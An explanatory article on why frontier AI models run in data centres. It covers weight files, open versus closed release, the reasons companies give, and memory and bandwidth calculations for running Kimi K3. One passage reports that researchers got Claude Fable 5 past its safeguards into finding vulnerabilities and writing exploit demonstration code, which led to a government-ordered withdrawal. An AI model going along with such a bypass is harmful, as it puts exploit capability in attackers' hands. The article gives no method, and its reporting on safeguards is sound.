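# Why AI systems run on company-operated servers: hardware requirements and the protection of model weights

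## What model weights are and where they can be run

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that does arithmetic on them. Most people who use the strongest models don't have a copy of the weights. They send a request over the internet to a data centre, where a computer runs the model and sends back the answer. The data centre belongs either to the company that made the model or to another firm that rents machines to that company.

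### Weights, training and inference

Models of this sort are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections running from each layer to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection. The weights are set through training, not by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned survey of the research (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), explains that the network works through examples during training, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve the next attempt. The first and longest phase of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). Shorter rounds of training then change the weights further to make the model better at particular tasks and at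 giving the sort of answer people want. When training stops, the final weights contain what the model has learned.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Three words average four tokens, according to RAND (2024), an American research institute. To write an answer, the program passes the text so far through all the model's layers, multiplying and adding with the weights in each. This produces a score for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 passes through the layers.

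In each round, the accelerator must read from its memory all the weights the calculation uses. In some models, that is every weight. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a small part of the weights, called the active parameters. The rest must still be accessible, since the next token may need a different part. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce many more tokens per request and so repeat the reading many more times.

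*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, describes how inference usually works. The software loads the weights into the accelerator's memory when the service starts, then reads them on every pass without modifying them, so the same copy may serve millions of requests. A conversation with a chatbot therefore does not change the model's weights. The company may use the transcript in later training, but that produces a new set of weights.

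A chatbot also includes software beyond its weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software for processing content. A system may include filters that block harmful requests or answers. Someone who obtained only the weights would have the part that generates text but would have to build the rest or do without it.

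### An expensive file that is cheap to copy

Model weights are stored on disk as one or more ordinary files, which a computer can copy as it would a film. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, reach terabytes, or thousands of gigabytes. Copying files that large takes storage space and time, but how hard they are to copy doesn't depend on what they cost to make.

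Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Anyone who wanted to reproduce such weights independently would need the data, the computing power and the accumulated engineering techniques.

Someone with a copy of the weights can skip all of this. RAND lists just two things they still need: computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. The architecture contains far less information than the weights. An engineer can memorize it, and an outsider may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Jain and colleagues conclude that a competitor could serve a copied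 model at negligible marginal cost. That is fair as a comparison with training, but it can mislead about the hardware, because a low price per token assumes machines that can hold the model, and for the largest models those machines are expensive.

Copying is also irreversible. In a 2024 report on widely available weights, the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, pointed out that developers who publish weights cannot afterwards withdraw access or moderate what people do with the model. A hosting site can take the file down, but people who already have it can keep sharing it elsewhere. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which anyone could remove it. Bengio and colleagues still regard takedowns as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated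 ones. Publishing weights also makes faults harder to correct. A company that runs the only copies of a model can repair a fault for every user at once, but after publishing the weights it can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it.

### Three arrangements

Developers can let other people use a model by publishing its weights, keeping the weights on servers that answer requests, or placing a protected copy on a machine at the customer's location.

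A model whose weights anyone may download is an open-weight model. Such models are often called "open source", but the term is usually wrong because it implies that more than the weights has been released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source AI. Some licences also restrict what users may do. These limits do not affect where the model can run. A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a machine at home or on one rented from a cloud company. The NTIA noted that neither option requires sharing any data with the developer.

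Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. In a ranking from 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduces, the four most capable models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla puts the average lag at about four months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months. Bengio and colleagues said in February that it could be up to a year. This small gap makes open-weight models useful for comparison, because they are large and capable but their developers don't control where people run them.

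A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish. Users reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send text to the model on someone else's server and receive text back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the weights remain on the server.

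The servers are "company-operated" only in a loose sense. Jain and colleagues write that, to meet demand, developers rent accelerators in data centres that belong to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The developer controls the software while the cloud company controls the building and the machines, and this division matters for security. Cloud companies also sell access to closed models alongside their other services, in which case they may operate the software too.

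Anthropic's Claude models are a current example. Microsoft's customers can buy Claude through a service called Foundry. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, they can choose a version that runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where Anthropic still operates the inference. Customers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), can use Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, where Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles logins and billing, or Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. According to the Bedrock documentation, *Data protection*, the developer delivers the model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that its own staff operate and the developer cannot enter. A cloud company under contract may therefore hold some of the copies of a closed model. Customers of all these services receive the model's answers but no file containing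 the model.

A protected copy of the weights is sent to the customer's premises, or in principle to the customer's own device, in a form meant to prevent the customer from reading or copying them. Companies have recently begun selling access to frontier models this way. On 2 December 2026 Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that Claude would run inside customers' own data centres for the first time. The customer supplies space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates the machines to security requirements that Anthropic set. The customer's programs send requests through the same Bedrock interface as before. Amazon intends the product for governments, regulated industries and firms in countries whose laws require certain data to stay on site. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*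 (2026) reports that the range includes Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

Google Cloud similarly supplies Gemini models on systems with Nvidia accelerators that a customer can buy and keep on site. The systems range from a single server to hundreds of racks, and one version has no connection to the outside world. They use confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated even from whoever operates the machine. In an announcement reported by CIO Dive, Google said it wants organisations with strict security rules to be able to use modern AI without giving up the protection of their data. The same kind of hardware can in principle protect the developer from the customer, which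 is necessary if a closed model is to run outside the developer's servers.

### Two questions

"Why can't I run this model myself?" is really two questions, and they have different answers:

1. Why do large models run in data centres at all?
2. Why does the developer keep the only copies?

The first is about hardware: how much memory the weights fill, how fast a chip can read them, and what it costs to serve one person compared with thousands. The second is about controlling the weights file, which is expensive to produce and can't be recalled once others have a copy.

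Hardware requirements and control of the weights are easy to confuse because both keep the strongest closed models in the same data centres. But an open-weight model may be so large that nearly everyone uses it through a data centre, even though the file is free to download. The NTIA observed in 2024 that large and heavily used models are the most likely to depend on commercial data centres, regardless of who holds the weights. A closed model might be small enough to run on a laptop, but users can't download it because its developer has chosen not to release it. When Claude runs in a bank's own data centre, the customer has the hardware but doesn't control the weights. So neither size nor secrecy alone explains where every model runs.

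The evidence on hardware comes from calculations of memory and speed, from where people choose to run open-weight models, and from tests on personal computers and phones. The evidence on control comes from the reasons companies give, the judgements of security experts, and experiments on copying weights. It also includes real leaks and campaigns to imitate closed models by training other models on their answers.

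## The reasons companies give for keeping models on their servers

OpenAI was one of the first companies to publicly explain why it would not release a model's weights. In June 2020 it began offering GPT-3, then the most capable language model, through an API. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) said that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. It also said that many of its models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations besides big companies could use them, and that an API would make them available to smaller businesses. Finally, it said that an API made misuse easier to deal with, because OpenAI could change who had access after release, which nobody can do with published weights.

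The point about size differs from the other two because it is a good reason to offer an API but doesn't justify withholding the weights. OpenAI could have published GPT-3's weights for anyone with suitable machines and still sold access to everyone else.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was new, and the company worried that people would use it for phishing emails or disinformation. It therefore chose a "staged release", publishing a small version first and larger ones after watching how people used it. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. OpenAI (2024) recounted this in a comment to the NTIA, which was collecting views on widely available weights.

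A company can slow or halt a staged release, but it can't take back the stages it has completed. With GPT-3, OpenAI could also withdraw access it had already granted, and it cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or deception. It started with a private beta and reviewed each customer's application before it went live, asking how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it.

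By 2024 OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt hackers, backed by several states, who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. It also listed benefits of published weights, including research on how models work internally and the freedom to run them locally, and said the best American AI ecosystem would include both open and closed models.

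### What the companies say now

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's view that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. The risks he had in mind were cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems, in which a model's aims differ from what its developers intended. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

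OpenAI has talked more about competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that one reason the company used to give for not releasing open models was that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own. In July 2026 a spokesperson described open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the company had not explained how that would work.

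Google publishes a family of smaller models, Gemma, and keeps its larger Gemini models closed. When Gemma came out in 2024, Google said it had tested the new models even more extensively than Gemini, because people can do more to defeat the safeguards of an open model, Fortune (2024) reported. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has more recently praised "a strong and secure open ecosystem" and said that responsible standards should guide the release of both open and closed models, according to financial news on the trading platform Webull. These statements explain why Google is careful with Gemma, but not why it keeps Gemini closed.

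### What a company can do with a model on its own servers

Keeping a model on its own servers lets a company charge for each use. When Anthropic relaunched its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After that they had to buy credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company that has published its weights can still sell access, but it competes with every other firm that runs the same model.

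The company can also watch for misuse and close accounts, as OpenAI did with the hackers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. It admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

Some of the most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block the answer if a request looks dangerous. They run on the server alongside the model, so users can't remove them and the company can replace them quickly. The company can also replace the model itself, or retire an old one to free the machines for something newer.

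None of this prevents all misuse. Anthropic says perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any provider today, and it expects people to find more. A company that runs its model on its own servers has a chance to notice a jailbreak and fix it.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a model that the public was already using. The company had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

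On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought this was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It argued that if the government applied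 this standard to the whole industry, new releases would essentially stop.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day.

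The withdrawal worked because Anthropic and its contracted cloud providers held all the copies. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come too late. But the control was imprecise, because an order about foreigners also shut out Americans. According to Anthropic, the capability that worried the government was also already available from other models, which stayed online throughout.

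The government can also use a company's control over access before a model is widely available. Axios reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in the same month to only a small set of approved customers, after a government request.

### The case for publishing weights

Meta was for years the best-known American company that published its most capable models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the practice in an open letter in July 2024. He wanted to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and he said that a major reason was Meta's experience of building its services on Apple's closed platform, according to Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*. He also argued that closing models won't keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively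 easy, as quoted by Hasnain in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters had a simpler explanation, which was that Meta had come late to AI and hoped to open up the field with a powerful free model.

Meta then became less open for a while. In July 2025 Zuckerberg signalled that it would not publish all of its most advanced models (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Only selected partners could use the model outside Meta's own apps, and Fortune (2026) described it as more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta cited safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

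In August Meta changed direction again. It published Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). In October it published a version of Muse Spark itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that it met the thresholds for release in the company's own risk framework.

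OpenAI has also published weights, releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Chief executive Sam Altman said the aim was "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible" and to enable new research (Fortune, 2025). He had given another motive for an earlier plan in an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which came out in a lawsuit between him and Elon Musk (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

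The argument intensified again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. This open-weight model performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and US officials began to consider restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic had not.

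The signatories argue that open weights let organisations choose a cheaper model when they don't need the best one, keep control of their own data and avoid being locked into a single provider. On safety, they argue that outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, while a closed model may fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They add that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

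Amodei agreed with much of this, including the points about competition and customers' control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years at best. Defenders may fare better in software, where they can sometimes fix a flaw the same day they find it. Whether wide access favours defenders may therefore depend on the kind of misuse, and Amodei wants testing before release to settle the question.

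Kimi K3 also raises a problem for the argument from misuse. If open-weight models are only months behind, keeping the best weights secret delays dangerous uses without preventing them. OpenAI accepted in its 2024 comment that the frontier capabilities of the time would eventually spread widely. It suggested using the delay to prepare, for instance by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could improve their defences. Project Glasswing does something similar. A few months may be enough to repair a lot of software, but it is not much time to prepare for a pandemic.

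### What users give up

People who use a closed model have to send their data to someone else's computer. This matters little to many users, but a law firm or hospital may have confidentiality duties that make it difficult, and a 30-day retention rule makes it harder still. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its analysis of Anthropic's position, says that open models remain important for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. Cloud services that prevent the developer from accessing the customer's data, such as Amazon Bedrock, reduce the problem, but the customer must then trust the cloud company.

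Users also depend on a product that may change while they are using it. A programmer whose requests Fable 5 answered in early June might have found in July that a new classifier blocked some of them and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using the same version for as long as the hardware lasts.

The most serious drawback is losing access altogether. For people who had built Fable into their work, the June withdrawal was "unprecedented and deeply jarring", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bove noted that the risk remains because the government could step in again. Open weights offer some protection, but less for people who use them through a hosting company, which could also withdraw the service. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese open-weight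 models would be a "big problem for doing research".

### Comparing the reasons with what companies do

Nearly everyone in this debate profits from the position they take. Companies with closed models benefit if governments are suspicious of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest firms. Amodei denies that he is trying to protect Anthropic from competition. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines to run it on. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it loses less by giving a model away than OpenAI would. Their statements alone can't establish these companies' motives, but each stated reason implies something about how they would behave if it were true.

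A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, because other companies could use published weights to sell access to the same model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, yet seven other companies were already offering it through their own APIs on the day of its release. If hardware requirements kept everyone else from running the largest models, those would be the safest to publish, but Google publishes its smaller models and keeps the larger ones. Meta's licence includes "limited commercial terms", so even a company that publishes its weights may want some say in who makes money from them.

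Claude and Gemini can run on protected machines in customers' own data centres. This is good evidence that the companies want to keep the weights secret even when the customer has the hardware. It can't show whether their motive is revenue or safety, because both would call for the same precautions.

The two versions of Anthropic's model are more informative. If controlling misuse is a real reason, companies should restrict the most hazardous models most. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and Anthropic released it to far fewer users. Hardware can't explain the difference, since the underlying model is the same. Revenue is also an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic could presumably have sold Mythos to many more customers. Exclusivity can be good publicity, but turning away paying customers is a costly way to get it. Meta's handling of Muse Spark also fits. Meta held the weights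 back on safety grounds and published a version after further safety training and testing. That evidence is weaker, since Meta set the thresholds itself and was under growing pressure from Chinese competitors by the time it published.

Misuse can't be the only reason, because then companies would publish the models they considered safe. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI acknowledged that people who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, but said the consequences were limited for the time being because even its most capable models were not "especially risky". It still did not publish the weights of GPT-4, or even of GPT-3, which was then four years old. The need for revenue explains that decision much better, and was the first reason OpenAI gave in 2020.

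## How much memory a large model needs

When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, it said that few organisations besides big companies could run its models. Outsiders can't check a claim like that for a closed model. For an open-weight model they can, because the developer publishes the number of parameters and the number of bits that each one occupies:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

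Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper comparing the designs of language models, described it as the largest open-weight release up to then. Moonshot stores most of the weights in 4 bits each. A byte is 8 bits, so at 4 bits per parameter the model needs 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB).

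### Fitting Kimi K3 into a machine

The published files are larger than that. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out accelerators, lists their measured size as 1,560.94 GB. The extra 160 GB comes from the storage format. The 4-bit weights are stored in blocks of 32, and each block needs an additional 8-bit number, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. Moonshot also kept some parts of the model at 16 bits, including the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it. The model dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* imply that about 2.72 trillion weights use the 4-bit format and take up 1.45 TB. The remaining 57 billion or so take up 0.11 TB, and the total matches the measured size.

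A top gaming graphics card has 32 GB of memory, enough for 2% of these files. A high-memory laptop with 128 GB could hold 8%. Data-centre accelerators usually come eight to a machine. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have 1,536 GB in total, about 25 GB too little for K3, according to the cloud company Spheron. Eight of the newer B300 chips have 2,304 GB, so the model fits with about 743 GB to spare.

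That spare memory also has to hold users' conversations. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, says that K3 "can barely fit" on a machine with eight B300s. It lists that machine as the minimum, with sixteen B200s as an alternative, and says that most commercial services use several machines. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast connections between them for efficiency.

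Older chips can also run K3 if there are enough of them. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB, so 20 should be able to hold the files, but Hyperstack needed 32, spread over four machines. It divided every layer equally among the chips, and K3's dimensions divide evenly by 16 or 32 but not by anything in between, so it had to use 32 because 16 don't have enough memory. The loaded weights also took up nearly a third more memory than an even split of the files would require, probably because each chip needs its own copy of some parts. The formula is therefore best treated as a minimum.

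### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per weight. At that precision K3 would need 5.6 TB, too much even for two machines with eight B300s each. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. The extra number attached to each block of 32 weights sets the scale for that block, so the same sixteen codes can represent very small weights in one block and larger ones in another.

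Rounding introduces errors, which get larger with fewer bits. Moonshot limited their effect by using rounded weights during the later stages of training, so that the model learned to work with them. This is safer than rounding a finished model, whose weights have not been adjusted for rounding.

Quantization saves memory even on chips that can't do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers directly, such as the H100. On Hyperstack's machines, the software kept the weights in 4 bits, expanded each block to 16 bits only when multiplying, and then discarded the expanded copy. This takes some extra time but very little extra memory.

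Other people can compress the published weights further. Unsloth, which produces compressed versions of open-weight models, recommends a 594 GB version of K3, at about 1.7 bits per weight, as a good balance between size and quality. Four B200s could hold it, as could a workstation with an unusually large amount of ordinary memory, but it is still more than four times the size of the 128 GB laptop's memory.

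To fit K3 on that laptop, each weight would have to take up less than 0.4 bits on average. A single bit can record only whether a weight is positive or negative, and most weights would have less than one bit. Some further compression may be possible, but someone with that laptop is better off choosing a smaller model.

Smaller models are also easier to fit into a data centre. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters. Its quantized version takes up half of one machine, since it runs on four B200s or B300s according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

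### Why the whole model must be at hand

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 93 layers. One layer has no experts, and each of the others contains 896 small networks called experts. For each token, a component called a router scores these experts and selects 16. Two more experts in each of these layers process every token, as do the attention layers. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 4%, for any one token.

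This greatly reduces the calculation required but not the memory. The routers select experts again for every token, and each layer's selection depends on the results of earlier layers, so the software can't load only the experts it needs in advance. Hyperstack advises customers to buy enough memory for all 2.8 trillion parameters but to expect an amount of computation closer to that of a model with 104 billion.

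Moonshot trained the routers to spread work across the experts, because a few overloaded ones would slow down a large server. There may be no small group of experts that processes most of the tokens, so keeping only the most popular ones may not be a practical way to save memory.

The active parameters determine how much the chips must read for each token. At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters would take up 52 GB. The real figure is higher because Moonshot kept 16-bit precision for most of the parts that every token uses. Based on the dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists, the chips read about 26 GB for the selected experts and about 111 GB for everything else, or roughly 137 GB per token.

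### How fast one person could run it

A chip must read the weights needed for each token before it can produce that token. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read per second, therefore limits its speed. Dividing the bandwidth by the bytes read per token gives the maximum number of tokens per second for one user. The table shows this maximum for three places where the weights could be stored, using typical bandwidths for current hardware.

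| Location of the weights | Bandwidth | Limit at 52 GB per token | Limit at 137 GB per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast solid-state disk | 7 GB per second | 1 token every 7 seconds | 1 token every 20 seconds |
| Memory of a high-end laptop, if it were large enough | 500 GB per second | 10 tokens per second | 4 tokens per second |
| Eight B300 chips | 64 TB per second | 1,200 tokens per second | 470 tokens per second |

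The solid-state disk is the cheap option. A 2 TB disk has room for all of K3's files, so the laptop can store the model even though it can't load it into memory. But the laptop would have to read from the disk again for each token, which takes 20 seconds. A 300-word answer is about 400 tokens, so it would take more than two hours. K3 also reasons in writing before it answers, which would make the wait longer.

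People can do better by keeping in memory the parts that every token uses and reading only the selected experts from the disk. Willison (2026) describes hobbyists doing this with several models, including Kimi K2.5, a 1-trillion-parameter predecessor of K3, on a laptop with 96 GB of memory. For K3 itself, the laptop would need to hold the 111 GB that every token uses. Reading the other 26 GB needed for each token from the disk would take nearly four seconds, so the 300-word answer would take about 25 minutes. More aggressive quantization would shorten this, with some loss of quality.

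A data centre is faster mainly because its memory is faster. Each B300 can read about 8 TB per second from its memory, more than a thousand times the speed of the disk, and eight of them can read different parts of the model at the same time.

Actual speeds are well below the limit, though. The vLLM developers measured K3 at 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight GB300s, which are B300-class chips in a different server design. That is about a quarter of the 470 in the table. With sixteen chips, which have twice the bandwidth, the speed rose only to 118. Reading the weights can't have been the main delay, or the speed would have risen much more. The chips also have to exchange partial results in every layer, and each of the many small steps in the calculation takes time to start. Much of the developers' work on K3 went into reducing these two delays.

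Speculative decoding gave a larger improvement. A small model drafts the next seven tokens, and K3 checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens that match its own predictions. Each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens in coding and other predictable tasks, but about 2.6 in creative writing, where the next words are harder to guess. The speed on eight chips rose to 331 tokens per second, or roughly 250 words. That is faster than people can read, but it is useful for long reasoning and for programs that act on the model's output.

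A machine that serves only one person spends most of its time reading weights and waiting. Operators avoid this by processing many people's requests in the same pass.

### Memory for the conversation

All users share the same weights, but each conversation needs its own memory. When the model generates a token, its attention layers use two sets of numbers for every earlier token: keys, which help determine how relevant that token is, and values, which carry the information it contributes. Recalculating the keys and values for every new token would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the KV (key-value) cache.

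Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters, is old but makes the calculation simple. It has 80 layers. For each token, every layer stores eight sets of keys and eight sets of values, and each set contains 128 numbers. At 16 bits, a number takes 2 bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

The model accepts conversations of up to 131,072 tokens, usually rounded to 128,000. At that length the cache takes up 43 GB. The weights would need only 35 GB at 4 bits, so a single user with a very long document could need more memory for the conversation than for the model. The chip must also reread the cache for each new token, which slows down long conversations.

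Llama's cache is already smaller than it could be, because the 64 comparisons each layer makes in parallel share keys and values in groups of eight. If each comparison had its own keys and values, the cache for the full conversation would take up 344 GB.

Newer designs shrink the cache much further. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a running summary that stays the same size however long the conversation gets. Only the other 24 have a cache that grows, and they store a compressed version of the keys and values. Based on the dimensions in SemiAnalysis' data, the cache takes about 28 KB per token at 16 bits, a twelfth of Llama's figure, although K3 has forty times as many parameters. A conversation of a million tokens would need about 29 GB.

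The log from Hyperstack's server matches this calculation, showing a cache of 3.62 GB for 140,352 tokens. The server had reserved only enough memory for that many tokens across all conversations, so a million-token document would not have fitted, although the company reports that the server ran with the full million-token window and the software accepted that setting.

The running summaries themselves take up a few hundred megabytes of memory from the start of each conversation, even if the user only asks a short question. That memory is well worth using for long documents, but less obviously so on a server with many short conversations.

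Developers can also move the cache out of the accelerator's memory. The Chinese company MiniMax (2026) did this with its M4 model because accelerators' fast memory is scarce in China. It first cut the cache per token to a quarter of its previous model's. It then put most of the remaining cache on solid-state disks and kept only the frequently used parts in fast memory. The software predicts which parts the next layers will need and fetches them while the current layer is calculating. This works for the cache because M4 reads only selected blocks of the earlier text, so it needs much less data from disk than it would if the weights were stored there.

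### Larger models and closed models

K3 was still about as large as open-weight models got in early December 2026. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same model with more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and needs about as much memory. Moonshot AI released its weights in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

MiniMax's M4 is slightly smaller, with 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active. MiniMax announced it at the beginning of December and promised to publish the weights, but had not done so by 4 December, according to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, M4 would need at least 1.37 TB of memory. It would read about 33 GB per token if all the active weights were in that format, so it could be noticeably faster than K3, but it would need nearly as much memory.

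Companies do not publish the sizes of their closed frontier models, so outsiders have to infer how much memory these models need from open models of similar ability. K3 is a reasonable choice for this comparison. When Moonshot AI launched K3, it said the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but did better than the other models in its tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

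However, a model's ability is only a rough guide to its size. In results that Mistral published and Stanciuc reproduces, the original K3 scored 21% on the same test. The two companies may have run the test differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 21% and 65.7%. Most of the gap probably comes from the additional training, which added no parameters. A closed model as good as K3.1 Pro could therefore be much smaller, if its developer trained it better, or much larger.

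The uncertainty matters less for people who want to run such a model at home. A closed model with only a tenth of K3's parameters would still need 140 GB at 4 bits, more than the 128 GB laptop has.

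## Why sharing a server among many users is cheaper

A chip that serves one person uses each weight only once per read from memory. If a hundred people are waiting for their next token, the chip can load a block of weights, apply it to all hundred requests and then load the next block. Requests processed together this way are called a batch. Each request gets a new token, and the chip reads the weights once instead of a hundred times.

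A server can process requests together even if they arrive at slightly different times. In a lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, former Google chip designer Reiner Pope describes a server that starts a new pass about every 20 milliseconds with whatever requests are ready. A request that just misses one pass joins the next, so it waits at most 40 milliseconds for its token, a delay too short for users to notice.

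### Reading and arithmetic

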